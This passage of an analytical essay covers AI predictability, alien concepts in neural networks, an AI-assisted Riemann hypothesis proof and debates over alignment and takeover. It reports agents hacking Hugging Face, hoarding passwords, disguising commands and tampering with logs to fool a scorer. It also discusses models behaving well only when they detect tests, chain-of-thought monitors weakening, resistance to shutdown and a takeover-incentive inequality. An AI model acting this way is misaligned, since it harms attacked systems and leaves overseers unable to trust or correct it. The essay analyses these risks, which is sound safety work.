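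Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that knows something has changed, when nobody has specified how. Its past behaviour then rules out nothing, however much of it the observer has seen. Relaxing their assumptions also makes prediction harder. For example, the range of possible preferences widens if the agent's beliefs are only roughly accurate, or if it pursues something that merely correlates with the goal people gave it. Watching the agent in several settings narrows the range, as does knowing something about how it represents cause and effect.

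The same limits would apply to a human doctor, yet we would be quite confident that the doctor would choose B. We assume that doctors share our general beliefs about how drugs work, so we imagine ourselves in the doctor's place and fill the gap in the evidence with those beliefs. We then dismiss the idea that B would suddenly fail for all 60 remaining patients. Doing the same may be reasonable for an AI that learned medicine from human textbooks, but its past choices can't show that. We would need evidence from elsewhere, such as its training or internal workings.

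### Predicting the general direction

People can still predict a lot about an agent without knowing exactly what it will do. One reason is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek similar means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the argument in 2008, and Bostrom later named the thesis. An agent that wants to cure malaria and one that wants to make paper clips would both get further with more money and computing power, and neither could continue if someone switched it off. Similarly, an engineer who found an alien machine full of cables might work out that it distributes electricity without knowing what the electricity was for.

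The Hugging Face agents behaved partly as this thesis predicts. OpenAI found that some of them stopped thinking about their own tasks and began gathering passwords, information and access because these might be useful to the group. A security planner who knew only that very persistent agents were working on impossible tasks could have guessed they would look for such things.

The planner would have been less likely to guess that some agents would sacrifice themselves. According to METR, agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, and some crashed or ended their runs in the process. This is surprising if each agent was pursuing its own task, but much less so if we think of the group as pursuing a goal. We can't use instrumental convergence to choose between these descriptions. The idea also applies only to systems that pursue goals with some consistency,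 and it's unclear how consistently current models do so.

A general prediction may also be too vague to act on. Knowing that Deep Blue will win doesn't help anyone beat it, and a company that expects its agents to look for a way onto the internet may not know which weakness they will use. Some precautions don't require knowing the weakness in advance. A computer with no connection to any network is safe from every attack that needs one, including attacks nobody has thought of. OpenAI's test environment was connected to a service for installing software, which could reach the internet, so its safety depended on whether the agents could find a flaw in that service.

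Quick detection is another way to manage without exact predictions. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company wasn't using its monitors on those tests, and the monitors work less well when a model writes down less of its reasoning.

### What tests can miss

Developers can test an AI far more thoroughly than anyone can test a person. They can make thousands of copies, put each one in the same situation and count the failures. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 10,000 runs without a failure, a developer can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. A service that handles a million requests a day could still fail nearly 300 times a day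 at that rate.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are like real use. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT normally uses. This is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but a developer who tested a model in one setup could misjudge the rate in another by a factor of a hundred.

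Testing agents one at a time can miss what they do together. Many of the agents that joined the attack did so only after reading messages from other agents, which a test of a single agent wouldn't have included. Pachocki says AIs trained today have to cope with many other AIs, in surroundings that are changing very quickly. Developers can test agents in groups, but they can't include models that other companies haven't built yet.

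A model might also behave differently because it suspects a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of real cases but always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. The developer would measure a failure rate of 0.1%. More tests of the same kind would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be ten times too low. Checking the chain of thought for signs of suspicion would help only if the model wrote its suspicion there.

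The Hugging Face agents knew they were in a test and still behaved badly. They thought a great deal about how to satisfy the scorer and very little about what a human reader would think. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the records, an agent had disguised the command it was running as a different one. The cases METR found were small, fairly obvious trials meant to fool the automatic scorer, but human investigators had to rely on the same records.

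Pachocki wants future AIs to keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. To test this directly, a developer would have to watch a model while it believed nobody was watching, and a more capable model should be harder to fool.

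## Whether people could understand what such an AI knows

An AI could answer every question honestly and still know things that nobody else could follow. Its explanation might depend on a concept that a human brain can't form. Or the explanation might use only familiar concepts but be too long to read or too badly organised for readers to find the point. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether any concepts are beyond us. Length and bad explanation became a practical problem in November 2026, when a mathematician working with an AI released a famous proof that he didn't fully understand.

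### Cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called a kind of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property or theory. A rat can't form the concept of an electron, whoever teaches it, and McGinn saw no reason why humans should be free of such limits. Anything we were closed to would still be real, just as electrons are real although rats can't think about them.

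McGinn's own example was consciousness. We know our experiences by introspection and our brains by observation, and he argued that neither could give us a concept of the property that connects the two. His case rests partly on the failure of all attempts so far to find that property, which we would also expect if the problem were very hard but solvable.

Daniel Dennett objected in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that the comparison with animals is misleading. A monkey isn't baffled by electrons, because it can't understand questions about them. So monkeys aren't an example of a mind that understands a question but could never understand the answer. This is a good reply about consciousness, since people can at least ask how it relates to the brain. It is less reassuring about AI, whose ideas might answer questions that we, like the monkey, couldn't understand well enough to be baffled by.

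### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. He starts from the result in computer science that an ordinary computer, with enough time and memory, can run any program that any other computer can run. A person with a pencil can also follow the steps of any program, so an AI couldn't carry out a kind of computation that is unavailable to people. It might have more speed and memory, but people can add to their own by writing things down and building machines. Deutsch regards the view that some things are beyond human understanding as little better than a belief in magic, because it implies that some things affect us in ways we could never explain.

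A person can follow the steps of a program without understanding it. Someone who worked out one of Deep Blue's chess moves on paper might have no idea why it was good. Similarly, a phone can run any program that fits in its memory, but it explains nothing by itself. Deutsch accepts that an explainer needs the right program as well as a universal computer. He thinks people have that program, but nobody knows what it is, so nobody can prove that it has no limits.

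Notebooks don't remove every limit on memory, either. To follow an argument, a reader has to hold its main ideas in mind together, and people can hold only a few at once. They manage by combining several ideas into one, as a chess player sees a castled king instead of a king, a rook and three pawns. If an idea had fifty parts that all affected one another, this might not work, and people might have to enlarge their brains to understand it. Deutsch would allow that, but his claim would then be about what people could understand with enlarged brains.

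### Languages that nobody could translate

Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a way of thinking completely foreign to ours makes no sense. We work out what speakers mean by assuming that they are right about most things. For example, a yawl is very similar to a ketch, but its second mast is further back. If a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", we would probably conclude that the friend uses the word for ketches, not that the friend has misjudged the position of a mast in plain view. If we couldn't translate any of a creature's noises, we would have no evidence that they were a language.

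Davidson argues that we don't understand truth apart from translation, so we can't defend the idea of a language that nobody can translate by saying that its sentences could still be true. We explain what makes the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" true by saying in English that snow is white. We couldn't give this kind of explanation for a sentence that nobody can translate.

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson's argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined a world in which nobody develops beyond the mental age of nine. Its people couldn't understand general relativity, but that wouldn't make the theory false. One of them might use Davidson's argument to conclude that there were no thoughts they couldn't translate, and would be wrong. We might be making the same mistake about minds more capable than ours.

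Nagel's example seems to me to refute the strong conclusion. Davidson's argument still makes it unlikely that people would find a system that learned from human text *totally* incomprehensible. We already agree with a language model about snow and boats. Such a system could have some ideas that we can't translate alongside thousands that we can. Davidson allowed for partial failures of translation, but thought we could never be sure whether they came from different concepts or just different beliefs.

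### The search for concepts that no human has

Davidson's argument is about languages, and most of what happens in a neural network isn't in one. Pierucci and colleagues therefore look for alien concepts among a model's internal representations. They call the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses M, and the part that people can match with concepts of their own H. Whatever is left over,

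X = M \ H,

consists of xeno-representations.

People can understand a new combination of familiar ideas, such as a mermaid, without having seen one. A better candidate for something they couldn't understand is a hypothetical model feature described by Pierucci and colleagues. It becomes active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. People can see that each overturns an expectation, but the model might be tracking something more exact, for which "overturned expectation" is only a rough label.

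Pierucci and colleagues use a counting argument to show that such concepts could exist. Let Z be the set of all states that part of a network could be in. Any subset of Z defines a property, which a state has if it belongs to the subset. Human descriptions are finite strings of symbols, so we could in principle list them all, starting with the shortest. If Z is infinite, Cantor's theorem shows that no such list could cover all its subsets, so some properties must have no finite description.

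But real networks store numbers with limited precision. If Z has N possible states, there are 2ᴺ properties, and anyone with unlimited paper could describe each one by listing the states that have it. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and argue instead that most properties would need very long descriptions. There are fewer than 2ᴸ⁺¹ strings of up to L binary digits, so nearly all of the 2ᴺ properties need a description about N digits long. Even ten 16-bit numbers have 2¹⁶⁰ possible states, so a typical property of them would take about 10⁴⁸ binary digits to describe.

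A model couldn't use a typical property, though. Its weights are a finite description of every distinction it draws. A trillion 16-bit weights take up two terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, far fewer than the 10⁴⁸ needed to describe a typical property. So nearly all the properties that are too complicated for people to describe are also too complicated for the model to use. The counting argument doesn't establish which distinctions a trained model does use, as its proponents acknowledge, or whether two terabytes of weights can be simplified enough for a person to understand.

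Finding out takes experiments. Pierucci and colleagues propose looking first for a structure that keeps recurring, without asking what it means. Researchers would then change it and measure some behaviour Y, to see whether

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

Here Z is the value of that structure, δ is the change, and "do" means that the researchers set the value instead of observing it. They would compare the result with random changes of the same size and repeat the test on new data. Then they would try to say what the structure stands for. If the structure and its effects stayed the same but different methods kept producing different interpretations, or none, the structure would be a candidate for X.

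That last step is the weak one, because failing to find a name doesn't show that there isn't one. Wilhelm Röntgen called his discovery X-rays in 1895 because he didn't know what they were, and physicists worked it out within 20 years. The lack of known examples is also weak evidence against alien concepts, because researchers usually start with a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and look for it in the network, so they mostly find the concepts they already had in mind.

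Pierucci and colleagues suspect that alien concepts are most likely to arise in AIs trained to cooperate. They describe earlier experiments in which agents that had learned a human language drifted away from it when developers rewarded them only for completing a task together, though the agents could still communicate with one another. Other agents performed almost perfectly using codes that people found hard to interpret. But people may find a code hard to interpret even if it expresses ordinary ideas, and all of Pierucci and colleagues' examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical. Trying to teach people an idea is a more direct way to find out whether they can understand it.

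### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so it is a good place to look for ideas that people don't have. Lisa Schut and colleagues did this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), then tried to teach four leading grandmasters what they found.

When AlphaZero considers a position, its search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers recorded the network's activity along both, z⁺ for the preferred line and z⁻ for a rejected one. They searched for a list of numbers v such that

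v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, and favoured lists in which most of the numbers were zero. Each v was a candidate for an idea that AlphaZero used in planning.

Many candidate ideas might have been useless or already familiar. To test whether an idea was useful, the researchers picked positions that expressed it strongly and used them to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They kept the idea if the weaker version then agreed more often with the full one in other positions that called for it. To test whether an idea was new, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than patterns from human games.

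Four chess grandmasters first chose moves in a set of positions without help. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions that involved the same ideas. All four matched AlphaZero's moves more often at the end than at the start, though some improved much more than others.

This is encouraging, but the study had only four players, all among the best in the world, and no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The researchers also threw out ideas that they couldn't teach to another version of AlphaZero, so the experiment couldn't measure how many of its ideas are unteachable. It does show that people can learn at least some machine ideas from examples, though perhaps without being able to put them into words, in which case they may not be able to pass them on.

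### Proofs that people made simpler

Mathematics is a harder test than chess because mathematicians want an explanation as well as a correct answer. For most of 2026, they got explanations fairly quickly. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*, the model combined known ideas from several fields, and human mathematicians have since cleaned up and extended the result. When a Claude model made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, two mathematicians at Anthropic checked the paper and wrote a concise version for experts.

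In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem consists of n statements, each of which can be true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of the statements. The task is to determine whether any assignment of true and false satisfies all the conditions. There are 2ⁿ possible assignments. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but the hypothesis was that any method's running time must grow at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above zero. The AI found a method for which no such c exists. The refutation came with a computer-checked proof, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

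The length of an AI's first proof is a poor guide to how hard its idea is. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* describes another of OpenAI's October results, a 49-page proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Within weeks, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he could summarise its argument in half a page.

### Seventeen million lines

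In 1859, Bernhard Riemann linked the spacing of the prime numbers to the points where the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that all the zeros that matter lie on one line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved this conjecture, known as the Riemann hypothesis. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, but no ordinary paper.

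In his announcement, Alpöge says that he chose the approach and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He says he has little mastery of one of the main areas involved and is presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. He expects someone to simplify the argument massively, and promises to write it up properly.

A footnote mentions a version in ordinary language of more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge later called the number a joke, Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports, but many people had taken it as a measure of how far the proof was beyond human reach. He also said that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

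Only 6.6% of the proof's code was the final argument, according to the Chinese report *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* from IT之家. The rest built up mathematics that the argument needed, much of it established theory that nobody had yet written in Lean. Volunteers tried to delete whatever the proof didn't use, but could remove only about 8%. Luke Sernau of Anthropic, again using Claude, removed far more. He replaced definitions with what they stood for until he had one long argument, simplified it, and then put definitions back in. He also found new ways to avoid some of the more laborious parts.

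On 25 November, Sernau and his colleagues released a readable version of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. Someone who read a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need more than 16 years to finish the original and less than four weeks to finish the compact version. They still might not understand it, and no mathematician had read it all the way through when it was released. Claude had written all the code, so a shorter proof doesn't by itself show that people understand it better.

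The explanations came from elsewhere. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes an account by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein that sets out the argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. For example, a whole number divisible by 1,000 must be zero or at least 1,000 in size, so if its size is less than 1,000, it must be zero. The real argument uses much more complicated objects, but the basic conflict between divisibility and size is easy to follow.

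To reach that conflict, Alpöge adapts an older proof of a simpler relative of the hypothesis. The older proof uses functions that equal zero many times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude suggested imitating this with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Dealing with the primes up to X takes about √X lifts, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this detail alone would astonish mathematicians.

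Longer accounts soon followed. Root.cz mentions two, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, both written with a lot of help from AI and neither fully reviewed by people. Srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* reports that a team in Zagreb also used AI to turn the whole proof into an article with a clearer logical structure. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a note of 2 December by Olga Holtz of Berkeley, is only six pages long. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) explains that Holtz takes a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. If the average of these samples stays below a certain bound, the hypothesis must be true, because a zero in the wrong place would make the average swing above it. The note proves this implication but relies on the Lean proof for the hardest part, which is showing that the average does stay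 below the bound.

In early December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quoted the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human fully understood the proof. But mathematicians had had only two weeks to learn a proof that draws on many fields, and nobody has reported a step that needs a concept people can't form. The neuroscientist Tony Zador notes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof required no new kind of mathematics.

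Its readers lack knowledge that a human author usually provides. Someone who spends years on a problem learns which approaches fail and why, and which steps are important. Superinteressante reports that Terence Tao calls this knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof. Alpöge has some of it for the parts he worked out himself. Readers have to rebuild it for the parts that Claude found, and only one of the more than 175,000 files in the original release contained any comments.

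### When there may be no short explanation

Some proofs might stay long however well people explain them. In 2016, three computer scientists proved that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no a, b and c with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. Their proof took up 200 terabytes, and an article about it was headlined *Longest maths proof would take 10 billion years to read* (2016).

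The method of this proof is understandable. It divides the possible colourings into a huge number of cases and shows that each one fails. But it doesn't explain why the limit is 7,824 rather than some other number, and there may be no explanation shorter than the cases themselves.

In any fixed set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, some short theorems have only enormously long proofs. If there were a formula for the maximum length of proof that a theorem of a given length could need, a computer could decide whether any statement was a theorem by trying every proof up to that length. No computer can do this for all statements, so no such formula can limit how long the proofs get. New axioms can shorten some of these proofs, but there will always be other theorems whose proofs are just as unmanageable. An AI with far more memory than we have could know such theorems and have no way to shorten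 their proofs enough for us to follow, even though each step was ordinary.

### Knowing that something is true without knowing why

Mathematicians can believe the Riemann proof before they understand it because Lean checks each step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, does the checking. If a proof has established A, and has also established that A implies B, the kernel accepts B. This check doesn't depend on what A and B are about or where the argument is heading. The kernel only has to apply a short list of rules correctly, millions of times. Mathematicians therefore have to trust only the kernel, which several groups have written independently in different programming languages, and not Claude or 17 million lines of code.

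People also have to trust that the code proves the right thing. Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, and the mistake can be hard to notice. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean if the numbers are natural numbers, so a formula with a minus sign might not mean what a reader expects. An unfinished proof can also contain the word "sorry", which tells Lean to assume a step for now. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) points out that this had allowed people to use the Riemann hypothesis in Lean before anyone had proved it.

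The Lean community took about a day to deal with these problems one at a time. According to a joint statement reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), experts had already vetted the definition of the hypothesis in Lean's mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result. Two programs confirmed that his theorem matched the library's definition exactly, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

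Mathematicians trusted computers to check proofs before AI mathematics. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked the formalisation community to check one of his proofs because hardly anybody else knew the area well enough. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that the computer confirmed it after half a year. Scholze could explain his proof, but at first nobody could explain all of Alpöge's. The Hindustan Times quotes the mathematician Frank Calegari, who wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

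A result that nobody understands is still useful. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026) cited Alpöge's Lean theorems within days of their release. Other mathematicians can build on the hypothesis in the same way, as many had already done by assuming it. But they don't learn why it is true, which is mostly what they wanted to know, since hardly anyone doubted the hypothesis. They also can't easily adapt an argument they don't understand to a new problem, though another AI might.

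### Why plans and motives are different

The Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to check in one respect, because everyone agreed on what it meant. Few other things an AI might tell us are like that. The Hindustan Times notes that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to the proof-checking software Lean.

Suppose an AI recommends releasing genetically altered mosquitoes to rid a country of malaria. Someone could write equations for the mosquito population, and Lean could check a proof that, under those equations, the population falls below 1% of its present size within five years. That proof might be as certain as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Lean couldn't check whether real mosquitoes follow the equations. The check also wouldn't reveal that the plan would starve the local bats, unless someone had included bats in the statement to be proved.

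Whether a proof is correct also doesn't depend on its author's intentions. Nobody had to ask whether Claude meant well when it suggested √X theta lifts, because 167 years earlier mathematicians had stated everything they needed from the result. People can't state everything they need from a plan that affects the world, so they rely on the planner's good intentions to cover what they leave out. An AI with bad intentions could satisfy every stated condition and still cause harm that those conditions don't cover.

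Verifying the motives themselves would therefore help, but no one knows how to state them formally. A researcher could prove that a certain pattern of activity in a small network never rises above some level. That would be reassuring only if the pattern really was the wish to deceive, which Lean can't check. If some of a model's motives depended on concepts we don't have, we couldn't even write down the statement we wanted to prove.

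Even a much simpler question about a model's state of mind can be hard to settle. Pierucci and colleagues describe a 2026 investigation by Anthropic into Claude models that had attacked real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulated. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it had reached the real internet. When the investigators made it clearer that the systems were real, the attacks didn't reliably stop. Anthropic warned against inferring what Claude believed from its chain of thought alone. The investigators had no definition of "believes it is in a simulation" to check the model against, so they had to weigh what it wrote, what it did and some weak evidence from inside the network.

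People can also rely on something they can't explain if they have tested it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. But trials work because there are many similar patients and everyone can recognise when a headache has gone away. An AI's advice about a peace treaty, or about how to train its own successor, might be tried only once, and it could take years to learn whether it was good.

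## Whether a human-like or an alien AI would be more dangerous

If people can't verify an AI's motives, the danger depends largely on what happens when those motives are slightly wrong. Some researchers expect human extinction in that case. Others think people could work safely with a quite alien AI, and that a human-like one would pose different dangers.

### Why alien drives might be fatal

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for extinction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

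1. Current training methods give an AI a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards during training.
2. The world that such an AI would most like is one that people would find almost worthless.
3. A superintelligence could take over the world and get what it most wants.

If all this is true, a superintelligence built by current methods would leave nothing that people value. People would die as a side effect of its plans, even if it didn't hate anyone.

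*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the book's online supplement, uses squirrels to explain where strange drives come from. Squirrels had to get through winter long before any of them could store nuts as part of a plan to survive and breed, so natural selection favoured the ones with an urge to hide nuts. Humans acquired a taste for sugar in much the same way. It led our ancestors to nourishing food, but the same taste now leads us to sweets because our options have changed.

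Yudkowsky and Soares think training also strengthens whatever improves behaviour most easily. If users reward the answers they like, the goals "help the user" and "get the user's approval" fit the data equally well. A model that learns to seek approval may be just as useful for spreadsheet work, but it could do serious harm to someone who is becoming psychotic and wants it to agree with them.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model is less like natural selection than the book claims. A breeder decides which trait she wants, looks for it in every litter and changes course if something goes wrong. This comparison makes the outlook better but not entirely reassuring, because breeding has made dogs friendly to people but has also produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

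Carlsmith also points out that natural selection couldn't have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. A language model, however, learns from human text what honesty and helpfulness mean before anyone trains it to be honest or helpful, so training can build on those concepts.

In *If AIs are trained on human data...*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that human data helps, but not by much. They compare it to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which makes success vastly more likely but still hopeless. Training doesn't choose a model's drives at random, the way monkeys hit keys, so the comparison illustrates their estimate of the odds but doesn't support it.

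The behaviour of current models gives the argument only limited support. Carlsmith found that when models deceived people or resisted shutdown, they mostly did so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task. He knew of no especially worrying case in which a model went rogue for a strange long-term goal of its own. The Hugging Face attack eight months later does little to change this, since the agents were mainly trying to satisfy an automatic scorer.

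### How wrong is too wrong?

The argument that an AI with strange drives would create a worthless world rests on an older idea, the fragility of value. Under this idea, even a small error in an AI's goals becomes disastrous if the AI pursues them with enough power. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the love of novelty. It might make people repeat the same "best" day forever. They don't expect this exact mistake, but they use it to show how much harm one omission could do.

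A toy model shows why an AI's power matters. Suppose a future's value to people is 4ab, where a is the share of resources spent on comfort, b is the share spent on novelty, and a + b = 1. An even split gives a value of 1. An AI that cares only about comfort would reduce the value only to 0.96 if it could raise a to 0.6, but to zero if it could raise a to 1.

But the result depends heavily on the formula. If the value were a + b, people would lose nothing when the AI neglected novelty. Even with 4ab, the value would still be 0.36 if the AI cared a little about novelty and gave it a tenth of the resources.

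Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI that cared slightly about people would simply set aside a small share of its resources for them. They argue that its other preferences would distort that concern, just as people who love nature might still want to remove its parasites. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. Or it might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. These illustrations show that "caring about people" can mean many things, but they don't show how likely an AI trained on human text would be to choose the terrible meanings.

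The argument may also prove too much, because it seems to apply to humans as well as AIs. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson summarizes it as the claim that we can predict little about what a mind will want in new circumstances from knowing how evolution or training shaped it. On this view, nobody could have predicted ice cream or the peacock's tail. But our own descendants will also live in circumstances very unlike ours. Carlsmith notes that the usual reasons for thinking value is fragile would apply even to small differences between two people. One can answer that AIs differ from us far more than we differ from one another, but then the argument needs an account of how much difference is too much, which nobody has worked out rigorously.

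### An alien AI that refuses to go rogue

Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that a slightly wrong goal would be disastrous in an all-powerful AI. He replies that developers don't need an AI they would trust to run the universe, only one that follows instructions and rejects what he calls rogue actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

He calls a motive "human-like" if it is built from human concepts, whether or not any human has it. An AI devoted to making paper clips, as people understand paper clips, would have a human-like motive in this sense. An alien motive is built from a concept that doesn't quite match any human one.

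He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty" instead of honesty. The two concepts agree on every case in training but differ on some others. An AI that rejects lies would be safe, and one that rejects "schmies", the schmonesty version of lies, might be equally safe if the cases where the concepts differ never come up or don't matter much. People also trust one another even though their ideas of honesty differ slightly.

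Rejecting an action is also different from maximising something. An honest person won't tell a lie today even to prevent herself from telling five next week. She rules out dishonest options and then chooses among the rest on other grounds. Carlsmith compares ruling out options in this way to recognising cats in photographs, which an image classifier can do well even if it uses odd features. Searching for the most cat-like image is riskier, because the search may find an image that the classifier gets badly wrong.

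Some AIs will still have to pursue long-term goals, since customers will want that, and power is useful for most such goals. Carlsmith's account of what might hold them back can be put roughly as an inequality. An AI has reason to attempt a takeover if

pG > (1 − p)L + I

where p is its chance of success, G is how much more it would get from success than from behaving well, L is what it would lose by failing, and I is its aversion to the act itself. Let G be 10, L be 20 and I be 1. If p is 0.5, the left side is 5 and the right side is 11, so the AI behaves. If p is 0.99, the left side is 9.9 and the right side is only 1.2. To stop it then, its aversion would have to be above 9.7.

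This explains much of the disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of a superintelligence that could take over with almost no effort or risk, so even slight ambition would be enough to make it try. Carlsmith is thinking mainly of less capable AIs that people can still restrain, and that could help people find a safer way to build the next ones.

Carlsmith's reply holds only if several things are true. Developers must be able to judge correctly whether an AI follows instructions in situations where it can't do serious harm. The AI must not be behaving well just to pass tests. Its good behaviour must carry over to the dangerous situations it actually meets, or at least fail there harmlessly. The instructions must also forbid the right things. Alien motives make it harder to trust that good behaviour will carry over, because people can't easily tell how an unfamiliar concept will apply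 to a new case. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to test an AI thoroughly at a fixed level of ability before giving it more freedom, instead of increasing its ability and freedom together.

Prohibitions can also leave gaps. An AI that is trying to make money and won't lie may mislead people without technically lying. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something similar when they refused to send a polite email because they considered it social engineering, but kept breaking into servers.

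Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to become less corrigible as it becomes more intelligent, meaning less willing to let people correct it or shut it down. In *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, they argue that solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, including safety rules. An AI would also have a reason to resist changes to its goals, just as most people would refuse a pill that made them enjoy murder. Yudkowsky and Soares think training would produce only an imitation of corrigibility that would pass tests but fail in a superintelligence.

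Carlsmith is right that imperfect motives don't imply disaster, and that nobody has shown corrigibility to be as fragile as value is supposed to be. Today's assistants follow instructions in many situations they were never trained on. But in most of those situations they would gain very little by disobeying, so their record is much weaker evidence of how a system that could succeed in taking power would behave. Carlsmith still thinks that relying on superintelligences with strange motives would be extremely dangerous, and that people should try very hard to avoid having to do it.

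### Pachocki's doubts about current training

Pachocki, who runs research at a company that is building these systems, worries in his essay *An Alien Mind* mainly about how an AI extends what it has learned to new situations. A hospital that tells a new nurse not to read patients' letters doesn't have to mention their email, because she shares the hospital's ideas about privacy and will apply the rule to email too. Pachocki argues that we can't assume an AI will extend a rule as a person would, because a different process produced the AI.

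He distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to do what someone asks, from value alignment, which is whether it acts on good principles when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when someone tries to manipulate it. Goal alignment has been very useful commercially, but he considers value alignment more important in the long run, and he sees weaknesses in both main ways of training it.

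In one method, another AI usually grades the model's actions against written principles, and training rewards the actions that comply. This works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. The other method relies on what the model learned in pretraining, for example by steering it towards a well-behaved persona. Pachocki fears that such a persona won't last through intensive training for results. A model whose thoughts still sound decent may learn to distort them to justify whatever achieves the goal, as people do when they talk themselves into something. He thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

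So a human-like persona could fail in a human way. Pachocki still reports progress, saying that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But nobody has a satisfactory theory of how training generalises, so developers have to check the results by watching what models do and think. This monitoring is getting harder, partly because models are becoming better at manipulating their own written reasoning.

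He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. He wants companies to slow down voluntarily until there are shared safety standards that developers must meet before continuing. Outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce these standards. He also asks governments to make international coordination a top priority.

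OpenAI is meanwhile directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, which Pachocki calls the only way to stay at the frontier. This is compatible with his proposal if one company can't slow the others by stopping alone. But every company can make the same argument, so the proposal depends much more on enforcement than on good intentions.

### Human-like minds with too much power

A human-like AI would avoid some of these problems, but people with ordinary human drives have often lied, killed and seized power. In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith asked his audience how they would feel about a human as an all-powerful dictator of the universe, and answered "Not great." Even perfect values wouldn't keep an AI from taking over, because more power would help it bring about more of the future it wanted.

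A human-like character might also react badly to an AI's circumstances. Companies copy, retrain and switch off their models, and test them with fake emergencies. A person in that position might become resentful or lie to protect themselves, and a character learned from human writing might do the same. Carlsmith adds that some safety measures would be unethical if the AI were enough like a person, so developers could have to choose between using those measures and treating the AI ethically.

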